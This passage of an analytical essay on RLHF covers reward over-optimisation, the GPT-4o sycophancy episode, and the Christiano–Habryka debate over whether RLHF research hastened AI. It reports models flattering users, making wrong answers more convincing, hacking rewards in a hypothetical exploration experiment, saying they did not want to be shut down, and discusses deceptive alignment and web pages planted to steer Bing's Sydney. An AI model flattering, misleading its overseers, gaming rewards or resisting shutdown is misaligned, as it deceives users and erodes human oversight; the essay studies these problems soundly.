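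Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the need for one by training the language model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answers more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the reinforcement learning formula also described how DPO and similar methods deteriorated. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across RLHF, DPO and best-of-n.

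Over-optimisation is therefore a problem with optimising hard for any imperfect proxy for what people want, and a poor reason to prefer DPO to RLHF. These experiments may also understate the problem, because a gold model can show where a smaller model has failed to learn the gold model's preferences, but not where people approve of something they shouldn't.

### Flattery

In AI research, "sycophancy" is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's published comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to give answers that scored highly on a model of those preferences sometimes made the answers less truthful.

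Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that gentle training should increase flattery when the reward model scores answers that endorse a false belief higher, on average, than answers that correct it.

For example, suppose a model endorses a user's mistake 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and the reward model scores every endorsement half a point higher than a correction. With a KL penalty of strength 0.5, the best policy under the RLHF objective endorses the mistake 54% of the time. Halving the penalty raises this to 76%. If the original model endorsed the mistake only 1% of the time, the rate under the first penalty would rise to only about 3%. A small bias in the judgements can therefore have a large effect, mostly where the original model's answers already varied.

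The rule is more complicated under harder training, because a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can increase flattery even if corrections score better on average. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that biased rewards were common and that the bias changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derived a penalty on agreement that stops flattery from rising above its original level while changing the trained model as little as possible. They described the earlier evidence on RLHF and flattery as mostly observational because it didn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

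The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI had released to ChatGPT's users by 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

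OpenAI's checks hadn't caught the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users. Like the people who judged the robot hand, these users had sincerely approved of a bad result.

Blaming RLHF for all of this would be too simple, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. According to the company, another reward had been keeping flattery down, so reinforcement learning can reduce flattery as well as increase it. The effect depends greatly on what the company rewards, and quick user ratings look like a particularly risky choice.

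### Wrong answers that sound right

More worryingly, RLHF may teach models to hide their mistakes. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with a standard RLHF process, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Some answers were to questions about a long passage of text, and others were computer programs.

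RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Rewarding the models for approval was enough to cause this, even though nobody had asked them to mislead anyone.

The effect should be largest when judges are short of time, as these were. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which even people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. It also cites OpenAI's finding that RLHF damaged GPT-4's calibration, so that the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right.

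These findings cast some doubt on InstructGPT's results. Labellers judged whether its answers contained invented facts, and found them in 21%. If RLHF also made the inventions harder to notice, the true rate was higher, and the improvement over GPT-3 was smaller than it looked.

### Fixable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems with RLHF by whether better practice could solve them. They called 13 problems "tractable" and 10 "fundamental", though they said the distinction was not sharp. Any method that fully solved a fundamental problem would no longer be RLHF. Their team of more than thirty included Dragan, Sadigh and Hadfield-Menell, who had worked at Berkeley on learning rewards from people.

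The tractable problems include careless labellers, labellers who don't represent the public, and malicious labellers who plant bad examples. They also include showing people too little to judge by, as with the robot hand, and the loss of variety in a model's answers after RLHF.

The fundamental problems mostly concern what human approval can measure. People can't judge work that is too hard for them, and a model can be rewarded for misleading them. Reward models can also generalize wrongly from correct labels. When people disagree, a single reward function tends to reflect the majority's preferences. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

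Comparisons can lose information even when evaluators answer honestly. In one of Casper and colleagues' examples, an evaluator always values action A at 1. The evaluator values action B at 10 after noticing its merits, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. B's average value is 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a system trained on those choices learns to prefer A.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that many of the fundamental problems with RLHF affect machine learning generally, so they aren't necessarily reasons to prefer another method. For example, people who can't judge a difficult proof probably can't write one for a model to imitate, either. Casper and colleagues advise using RLHF as one of several safety measures that fail in different ways.

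### One change, two scores

Nearly everyone accepts the measurements of InstructGPT, but people still disagree about whether it was progress in alignment or in capabilities. This is largely because OpenAI defined an aligned model as one that does what its user intends, and measured this mainly by asking people which answers they preferred. A customer would choose between two products in much the same way, so both sides can count the whole 73% preference for RLHF over imitation as evidence for their view.

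We could instead define capabilities as what a model can do with skilful prompting. By this definition, RLHF added little. GPT-3 could already answer questions about computer code, but it needed careful prompting, whereas InstructGPT usually answered when asked. RLHF also made the model worse at some tests of reading comprehension and translation, and mixing ordinary text into the training only partly reversed these losses. But an ability that most customers can't use is worth little to them, so RLHF could still bring in money for larger models by making such abilities easier to use.

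Obedience also makes alignment harder to judge. A model that writes more toxic text on request is following its user's intentions more closely. Whether this makes it better aligned depends on whether alignment means serving the user or avoiding harm to everyone else.

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, proposed testing how closely results on safety benchmarks follow general capability. The researchers combined the results of dozens of models on standard tests into a single capability score, and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with it. A company could therefore train a larger model and present the resulting improvement on these benchmarks as progress in safety. The researchers wanted safety research to concentrate on goals that general progress doesn't already achieve.

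Checking whether a benchmark correlates with capability is a good way to catch misleading claims, but it isn't a reliable way to decide what matters. A truthful model is safer than an untruthful one even if it became truthful by knowing more. A correlation across many models also doesn't show how a particular change in training affects a particular model. And a benchmark unrelated to capability may also be unrelated to danger.

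RLHF greatly increased people's preference for a model's answers but barely changed the model's results on academic tests, so by Ren and colleagues' standard it looks like the right kind of safety research. But their score measures knowledge and reasoning. Benchmarks of this kind also don't measure sales and investment, which are the main worry of most people who think RLHF sped up AI.

It seems best to judge each of RLHF's effects separately. In 2022 it made language models much more useful and obedient and somewhat more truthful, but no safer when a user wanted to cause harm. Later work found that it can also reward flattery and persuasive mistakes. These results don't show whether RLHF will help control systems whose work people can't judge, which was the safety researchers' long-term purpose.

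### How much human preferences still matter

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. Programs can check many answers in mathematics and programming, and another model can judge answers, as in Anthropic's 2022 work on harmlessness. OpenAI said in 2025 that it first trains ChatGPT to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models. It then rewards answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for following its published rules, and for being answers that users like. OpenAI didn't say how much weight it gave each of these.

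DPO replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning, but it still needs a person or a model to judge which answer is better. A company that switches to DPO no longer uses RLHF in the narrow sense, though it may still depend on the same human judgements.

There is also evidence that piling up more comparisons brings shrinking returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, trained much smaller reward models on them, and measured how far the answers improved. The improvement was roughly proportional to

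√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. If K isn't the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 improves the result by only about 12%. The reason is that training on comparisons resembles picking the best from a pool of random candidates. A pool ten times larger usually contains a better candidate, but only slightly better. The formula also implies that developers should let a model drift further only as the logarithm of the data grows, because drifting beyond that risks over-optimisation.

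The labels came from a model, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of human judgements directly. The theory also assumes that developers choose each new pair without using what they have learned about the answers. Developers who keep collecting judgements of their latest model, as Wolf and colleagues did in simulation, may do better. Even so, a company that already has a large set of comparisons probably has more to gain from better judgements, or from judgements about new kinds of task, than from more comparisons like those it has.

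People's preferences matter most where no program can check the answer, as with tone, advice and most writing. Lambert describes RLHF's achievement as making chatbots "a bit better to use". He also lists the stock phrases of early chat models, such as "As an AI language model" and "Certainly!", among the common signs of over-optimisation. The GPT-4o episode suggests that human feedback still had a strong influence in 2025, when adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training helped to change ChatGPT's character in a single update.

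## Christiano's 2023 assessment and the replies

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He still stood behind his reasons for doing it, and he explained why he wasn't persuaded by the arguments that RLHF research had done more harm than good. Although he wrote nearly the opposite, people sometimes cite the piece as a confession that the work did harm.

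He defended RLHF research in general less strongly. He denied that improving or studying RLHF was automatically alignment research or worthwhile, and he wanted researchers to show that their work would help with an important failure. He was interested, for example, in training models to answer correctly when human overseers can't easily judge the result, and in cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers.

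The idea that he confessed probably comes partly from a footnote he added between September 2023 and May 2024. In what he called a wild guess, he wrote that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI progress, but not the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

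The footnote is attached to the most disputed sentence in the post, which begins "RLHF is just not that important to the bottom line right now." In it, Christiano wrote that his acceleration of AI was in some sense big, and that it would be wrong to dismiss it as "not that important". This softened his original wording, but he still thought RLHF was great. He didn't see bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week as a major downside, partly because people did so little to reduce AI risk in a typical week of 2018.

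### His case for having done it

Christiano had long expected simple versions of RLHF to run into problems, but he didn't know whether those problems would become fatal before or after AI was powerful enough to transform society, including alignment research. If they became fatal only afterwards, a basic method that worked for a while would be very valuable.

He also thought researchers have to build basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. A safety researcher who warns that RLHF won't fix some speculative problem will convince few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem. Building the system also tests the warning, and Christiano thought the safety community was taking weak arguments too seriously.

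Christiano thought that a lot of earlier alignment research addressed problems that RLHF solves and missed the important ways in which it fails. Asked by a reader for an example, he named much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning, whose main advantage was often that it needed less data, and whose conclusions about what people wanted were predictably worse than those of RLHF. That advantage mattered much less once the 2017 experiment had shown that comparisons were easy to collect. This seems to me the best-supported part of his case, because it depends on a result that he and his colleagues obtained.

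Christiano also argued that more ambitious methods use the same parts as RLHF. He considered debate and recursive reward modelling, which both build on RLHF, plausible ways to align "mildly superhuman systems". In his view, working on RLHF also taught people how to turn a theoretical proposal into a working system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, often dismissed plans as too complicated to work, but Christiano thought some of those plans were not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters. The value of the shared parts depends on how well the more ambitious methods work, and debate is still unproven.

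He then argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway, because it becomes more commercially important as models improve. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so he expected their accidental contribution to be small unless the details of a case showed otherwise. One commenter objected that most machine-learning researchers aren't trying to build powerful general AI either, so counting them all exaggerates the competition. That is a fair objection to the general rule, but Christiano had already allowed for exceptions. He complained that critics rarely looked at the details realistically.

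His last argument was that withholding RLHF to slow AI down gains less time than it seems. Without RLHF, he argued, people would underestimate what language models can do, so progress would be slower for a while and then speed up abruptly when they found out. He similarly preferred a world in which training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because companies already spending close to what they can afford can't suddenly spend ten times as much, as companies that have spent little can. He thought such effects would cancel most of the benefit of delay, especially because he expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study.

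*A note about differential technological development*, an essay on the trade-off between alignment and capabilities, takes the opposite view of which time matters. Its author distinguishes research that many people can do in parallel from research in which each step has to wait for the one before. Hiring more people speeds up only the parallel kind. The author expects at most a handful of years for the step-by-step kind once an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth of ability, exists. On this view, anyone who speeds up AI to get better experiments is using up time for step-by-step research, which is scarcer than time for parallel research.

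### Hidden problems, imitation and dead ends

RLHF trains models not to do things that look bad, so critics worry that it hides the symptoms of deeper faults. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, or with a deliberately weak overseer whose judgements a stronger one can check. He thought RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. He also doubted that leaving superficial problems unfixed would force anyone to look for a deep solution, because developers had many other quick fixes to try first.

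Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing, which gives some support to both sides. The result matches what the critics feared, but the researchers discovered it by using RLHF in a controlled study, which is close to what Christiano had proposed.

A commenter on the post argued that the most convincing demonstrations of this kind may also advance capabilities, because a small model's misbehaviour is most informative if the model acquired its abilities in the same way as a future dangerous one. Suppose researchers are training an agent that could hack the source of its reward. They punish it whenever a simple search shows that it is close to doing so, and it stops. To make the test more realistic, they also reward it for exploring. The agent behaves well for a long time while it learns about its surroundings, then hacks the reward in a single episode. The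 researchers have learned something about betrayal, but they have also shown that rewarding exploration makes agents more capable.

Christiano answered that the important thing was to give a weak system the same motive to betray its overseer, which didn't require dangerous abilities. That works for the examples he had in mind, in which a weak model overpowers a weak overseer. He accepted that other experiments, such as fine-tuning a model to see how close it is to dangerous abilities, carried real risks. He thought outside oversight was reasonable, since researchers tend to underestimate the risks of their own work.

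Another objection is that a model trained to win approval is less safe than one that imitates people or predicts text. Christiano thought this was probably false if the models were equally useful, though he was unsure and expected the differences to be small. In the comments he granted "a simple reason imitation is safer", which is that an imitator won't deliberately do things the demonstrator wouldn't do, while a model trained with RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to earn its reward.

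*Compendium of problems with RLHF* illustrates this with a story from Christiano. OpenAI over-trained a model to write positive text, and the model settled on wedding parties as the most positive subject. Its text ended up at a wedding whatever the prompt, whereas the original model could have continued a passage in many directions.

Some of the other evidence against RLHF was weaker. One critic cited a post about models losing the variety in their answers, but another commenter pointed out that the post was about text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained with supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. RLHF can also reduce variety, however. People also mentioned an Anthropic model trained with RLHF that said it didn't want to be shut down, but Anthropic had found much the same behaviour in large models without RLHF.

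Imitation therefore has one clear safety advantage, but Christiano was comparing equally useful models. People can get a model that predicts text to do more than its demonstrators could, for instance by asking it to continue a document supposedly written by a future AI. Christiano thought that was "radically less safe" than imitating demonstrations in a laboratory. If he was right, imitation loses much of its advantage when people try to get superhuman work from it.

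The broadest criticism is that human evaluation can't align powerful AI at all, so RLHF was a first step in the wrong direction and made a hopeless approach look respectable. Christiano agreed that this would be a strong argument if true, because most of the benefits he claimed for RLHF wouldn't exist. But he thought nearly all the reasons for expecting failure applied to systems beyond human level, and nobody knew how far beyond. He also considered deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while waiting for a chance to pursue other goals, an open empirical question. He thought the existing arguments made it plausible but couldn't justify a probability of 90% instead of 50%.

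This is a good answer to people who are certain the approach will fail. Someone who thinks failure is only likely can still object, because they have to discount the benefits by the chance of failure, while the acceleration of AI happens either way.

### Ten billion dollars

The remaining charge was that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that imitation worked nearly as well, that developers had other ways to fix obvious problems, and that the issue had little effect on revenue at the time. He also disliked trying to slow AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. It reminded him of campaigning against improvements to the tax code so that taxes would be more painful and the public would oppose new ones.

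In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) compared practical alignment work to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so the controls help make the nuclear threat possible. He thought newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting racist messages in 2016. Nielsen admired Christiano's honesty but thought he was "only partially facing up" to how much his work would hasten superintelligence.

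"Nearly as well" does look too strong as a description of quality, because people clearly preferred InstructGPT to its imitation-trained equivalent. But Christiano was talking about revenue, which the InstructGPT experiment didn't measure.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, tried to put a price on it. In the comments on the post, he estimated that ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, chiefly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which he considered almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also didn't think that RLHF had been inevitable. A year and a half had passed since GPT-3, by his count, and no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF process, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the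 same people. (The gap was nearer two and a half years, which helps his argument.)

Christiano at first found the $10 billion unreasonable. So many things had influenced investment, from the existence of OpenAI to the training of Google's own language models, that crediting each with an effect this large would explain far more variation than there was. He later noticed that he had added up the effects when he should have added up their variances. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Another commenter pointed out that counterfactual effects can also add up to more than the total. If a company has two founders and neither would have started it alone, each founder's counterfactual effect is the whole company.

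Habryka then explained his figure. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, including what companies such as Google and Microsoft spent internally. He thought that it varied by about 50% from year to year and that about half the variation depended on which products took off:

$200–500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50–125 billion

ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of this to be worth $10 billion, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. Ten billion dollars was only 2% to 5% of the total, and Christiano was "probably happy to agree" with that.

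The agreement depends on the total, which another commenter thought was far too high. The commenter calculated that if four large companies each spent $50 billion, each could pay for about 55,000 people to work on AI, with generous allowances for equipment. The commenter guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion between them. In that case $10 billion would be a larger share, and Christiano might not have accepted it.

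### From dollars to weeks

The two men still disagreed about how much the extra investment would speed up AGI. Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

Most of the gap comes from two assumptions. Habryka thought that much of the new money would go directly into building AGI, so each dollar would matter three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment, though he was very unsure of the multiplier. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest must come mainly from Habryka's other assumption, that there was a small chance ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He worried more about the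 entry of Google and Microsoft than about the lost weeks, because he thought they were less careful than the existing AGI labs and would make regulation harder. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome regulation that hurts smaller competitors.

They disagreed even more about how much of this was due to RLHF. Christiano attributed most of it to ChatGPT's easy public access, and thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations.

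| What the estimate covers | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's effect on AI investment | About $10 billion | 2–5% of the total, if Habryka's total is right |
| Time lost because of ChatGPT's release | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | At least half | Small |
| Time lost because of RLHF's part in ChatGPT | At least 4–8 weeks (implied) | A small part of 1–4 weeks (implied) |
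| Time lost because of Christiano's work, 2017–2020 | No estimate | A few days |

Christiano's "few days" is an estimate for one person's work, while Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks is for a product launch, so the two aren't directly comparable. Christiano's figure also includes his contribution to early language models and leaves out everyone else who worked on RLHF. The estimates may be compatible. If four to eight weeks were lost because of RLHF and Christiano deserved a tenth of the credit, his share would be three to six days. Dividing credit this way is crude, just as it would be to split a company's impact between two indispensable founders, but the calculation shows that his footnote doesn't settle the argument about RLHF.

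The table also leaves out what would have happened otherwise. Christiano expected the public to discover what language models could do by the time of GPT-4 at the latest, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT. He therefore wanted to ask how many dollars had arrived early, and how early. He said that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3's success, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka was unconvinced, since Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided it if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano hadn't influenced.

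Habryka had another reason to distrust arguments about what other people would have done. He recalled that defenders of RLHF had told him for two years that a lack of it couldn't be holding back commercial products, because profit-minded researchers would already have been working on it. He thought Christiano had said this too, but admitted he might be misremembering. ChatGPT's success makes the argument less convincing, though it doesn't refute it if Christiano is right about imitation. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

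### What Sydney showed

Microsoft seemed to provide a test in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, Sydney showed what companies could achieve with the next best method, and that the result was "economically unviable".

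This would be strong evidence against Christiano's view that imitation was a good substitute, but it rested on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model. Gwern also thought Microsoft had trained it poorly. Another commenter agreed, noting that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages there to influence it. Habryka accepted that poor training data might be to blame, though he was sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to solve the problem with more supervised training and no RLHF, the chatbot would still behave much worse than ChatGPT.

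Another commenter had suggested that RLHF may improve a model's good answers only a little but do much more to prevent its worst ones, and that a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about the worst. Sydney is better evidence for this suggestion. The tests that found only modest differences between OpenAI's models used ordinary questions, so they couldn't have detected an effect on the worst answers. If the suggestion is right, Christiano underestimated RLHF's commercial value by looking at typical answers. Even so, Sydney doesn't show that careful imitation would have failed.

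### Alignment as part of the product

By October 2023 Christiano was putting more emphasis on the commercial value of alignment in general. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he agreed that alignment techniques would work just as well for authoritarian governments, and said that some degree of alignment makes AI "much more usable". He described AI technology as a basket of both capabilities and ways of getting AI to do what its users want. Anyone who improves alignment reduces the risk of an AI takeover, but also contributes to every other harm that AI can do.

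He conceded that a world without alignment research would have a bigger buffer against malicious uses of AI. But he thought forgoing that research would sacrifice more than almost any other way of keeping the buffer, and that it would be much better to limit computing power or not build the powerful AI. In his view, a policymaker worried about AI should remove the other things in the basket first. This moves him closer to Nielsen on the general point, but it doesn't contradict his January claim, which was about how much RLHF mattered to revenue at that moment.

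Nielsen (2025) took the criticism further in a talk, *ASI existential risk*. He argued that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it gives people, for example to design a pandemic virus, whether or not the AI goes out of control. Aligning one company's model doesn't remove that danger, because others can build models without safeguards or strip the safeguards from existing ones. He cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that fine-tuning an open model to be much more helpful with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen concluded that much alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities without protecting the world from them.

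Nielsen's argument would apply even if RLHF worked perfectly, so Christiano doesn't answer it by pointing to what can be learned from RLHF's failures. His remarks about the buffer are a better reply, but in them he assumes that limiting computing power is a realistic alternative. If it isn't, a buffer with serious drawbacks might be the only one available.

The argument about RLHF itself has changed less. A commenter on a later LessWrong post, *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, replied that Christiano had probably never intended RLHF to give AI human values. The commenter considered it useful if AI develops gradually and people need helpful behaviour from models in the meantime. On whether RLHF had done more harm than good, the commenter wrote that "this argument has been had" and suggested that the remaining disagreement was really about AI risk.

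### If someone else would have done it anyway

One commenter on Christiano's post argued that his work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have.

Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect of almost everything in science and engineering. By the commenter's reasoning, a company that scaled up language models would have no effect on AGI either, because someone else would have done it eventually. And if RLHF wasn't inevitable, its harm still has to be compared with its benefits.

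He was right that the dilemma fails as the commenter stated it, but a version of it survives. Inevitability makes the benefits smaller as well as the harm. Christiano can't say that the harm was small because others would soon have done the same work, and then count the benefits as though nobody else would have. To come out ahead, he needs the early start to have helped research by more than it hastened products:

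net effect = b × (months gained for safety research) − h × (months gained for commercial AI)

where b is the value of an extra month of research and h is the harm done by a month of faster commercial progress. Christiano did offer a reason to think that the first number of months was larger. His team worked on RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, and companies would have adopted it when it began to matter to them. Safety researchers might therefore have gained years while products gained only weeks. He also thought it useful to steer developers towards a method with a reward they could adjust, instead of a collection of quick fixes.

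But Christiano admitted that researchers mostly couldn't use the extra years. Most follow-up work on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and methods that break up hard questions to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he was wrong about the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. He acknowledged that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked better with small models. He called this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact.

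If debate needs models a hundred times larger than Christiano expected, that is evidence for his view that the most useful safety research happens later, with more powerful systems. But it also weakens another part of his case, because it makes the early start on RLHF less valuable. The remaining benefits are the knowledge that human comparisons were affordable, the experience of the people who built the systems, and some years of improvement to the basic method. These benefits are real, but much smaller than the ones he was hoping for in 2017.

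Christiano thought his critics could make a better argument. In the same discussion, he wrote that the big case for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped train language models at all, and that RLHF was not the main problem.

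## Whether safety researchers hastened large language models

Christiano treated RLHF and the training of language models as separate charges against safety researchers, but Dario Amodei has since connected them. In a filmed conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, which the company released in late 2024, Amodei called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", referring to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because the existing models "weren't smart enough" for it. If he is right, RLHF's effects on AI progress include part of the effects of those two models, which could amount to much more than the weeks Christiano and Habryka argued about.

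In the same exchange, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, a physicist who had worked part-time at OpenAI, recalled that language models were attractive because of a worry that powerful AI might not understand human values or even be able to communicate with people. Another founder, probably Chris Olah, added that Amodei's safety team had done the scaling work partly to forecast AI trends, so that people would take the team and its concerns seriously.

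Karen Hao tells a longer version in *Empire of AI* (2025), a book on OpenAI. Hao began reporting on AI in 2018 and spoke to OpenAI's leaders and scientists, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argued from Hao's reporting that Amodei and the colleagues who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic were in effect "moderate accelerationists", who sped up AI while giving flawed safety reasons.

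Ellen says the argument is "not a balanced analysis". It leaves out many nuances, and Ellen admits that it wrongly implies the safety group built GPT alone. Ellen also gives almost no weight to the safety research that larger models made possible, because Ellen believes nobody can keep artificial general intelligence under control. Readers who don't share that belief will probably weigh the harm and benefit differently, even if they accept every fact in the argument.

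A critic who holds RLHF responsible for hastening language models has to show that RLHF needed better models, that this need led OpenAI to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, that those models drew in rivals, and that progress would otherwise have been slower. Safety researchers could also have hastened language models for reasons unrelated to RLHF. In that case, Ellen would be right that they sped up progress, but Amodei would be wrong about why they did.

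### Whether RLHF needed larger models

RLHF needed better language models than OpenAI had in 2017, when Christiano's prototype gave disappointing results. GPT-2 did better two years later, though it summarised mostly by copying.

It is much less clear that RLHF needed GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's 2020 summariser and InstructGPT both worked well with 1.3 billion, fewer than the largest version of GPT-2 had. Nobody could have been sure in 2019, when Amodei was arguing for a much larger model, that so few would be enough. A researcher who had just seen GPT-2 copy sentences might reasonably have blamed the copying on its size.

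Amodei's remark fits debate better than it fits RLHF. In an August 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether safety research requires the largest models. Amodei recalled that when OpenAI's researchers wrote about debate and amplification in 2018, they expected these methods to go beyond what human feedback could do. But the quality of the models limited attempts at debate. Two models have to argue coherently enough for a person to judge them, and Amodei thought this took the most capable models of the time or even better ones. Christiano's admission that he had underestimated the necessary size by about two orders of magnitude supports this view.

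### Why OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3

Alec Radford's GPT-1 got little attention at first, but Hao reports that it led OpenAI to give Radford more computing power. Amodei wanted to move human feedback beyond simulated backflips and found GPT-1 too limited. He told Hao in 2019 that his team wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on", one strong enough to discuss human values and preferences meaningfully. He and Radford began working together, with Radford gathering a larger and more varied collection of text while Amodei and other safety researchers trained increasingly large models, ending with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

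The 2019 interview is the best evidence that RLHF was a motive, because Amodei gave it before GPT-3 existed and more than three years before ChatGPT raised the question of blame. But it doesn't show that RLHF was the only motive, and Amodei has given another. When Patel asked how he had come to see language as the way forward, he talked about capabilities and didn't mention RLHF. He said that predicting the next word of a story requires working out what the characters know, and that predicting the next symbol of a sum requires doing the arithmetic. GPT-1 convinced him because it needed only a little extra training to do many other tasks, which put it "sort of halfway to everywhere".

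Amodei's belief in scaling was older still. He dated it to between 2014 and 2017, starting with his work on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, where he saw steady improvement as he added layers, data and training time. Just before OpenAI started, Ilya Sutskever, who became its chief scientist, told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei then saw the same pattern in video games and robotics. He would probably have wanted to scale up language models even if nobody had thought of training them on human feedback.

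Hao reports a different safety argument for GPT-3. OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 might be dangerous, and larger models might be more so. Amodei argued that OpenAI should therefore scale as fast as possible but hold back the result, to give itself a longer lead over other developers. Microsoft was about to supply a computer with ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once, when a training run on a few dozen chips was considered large.

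Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some thought smaller steps would be more scientific and predictable. The company's other leaders backed him for their own reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to attempt the most ambitious project he could.

OpenAI also had a financial reason to build better language models, whatever Amodei's team wanted from them. Early in 2019, Microsoft was considering an investment in OpenAI, and Bill Gates was the one holdout. He hadn't been excited by a program that played the video game Dota 2 or a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. He wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about science. Some of OpenAI's researchers wondered whether a larger GPT-2 might win him over, and in April they took one to Seattle. It impressed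 Gates just enough for the $1 billion deal to go ahead.

The forecasting motive is believable, because the same group had used research to win credibility before. In the co-founders' conversation, one founder called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* almost "a kind of political project". The paper collected problems that people already agreed were reasonable, and its promoters talked to about twenty researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. The founder no longer thought the paper had picked the right problems, but still valued the consensus it had helped create.

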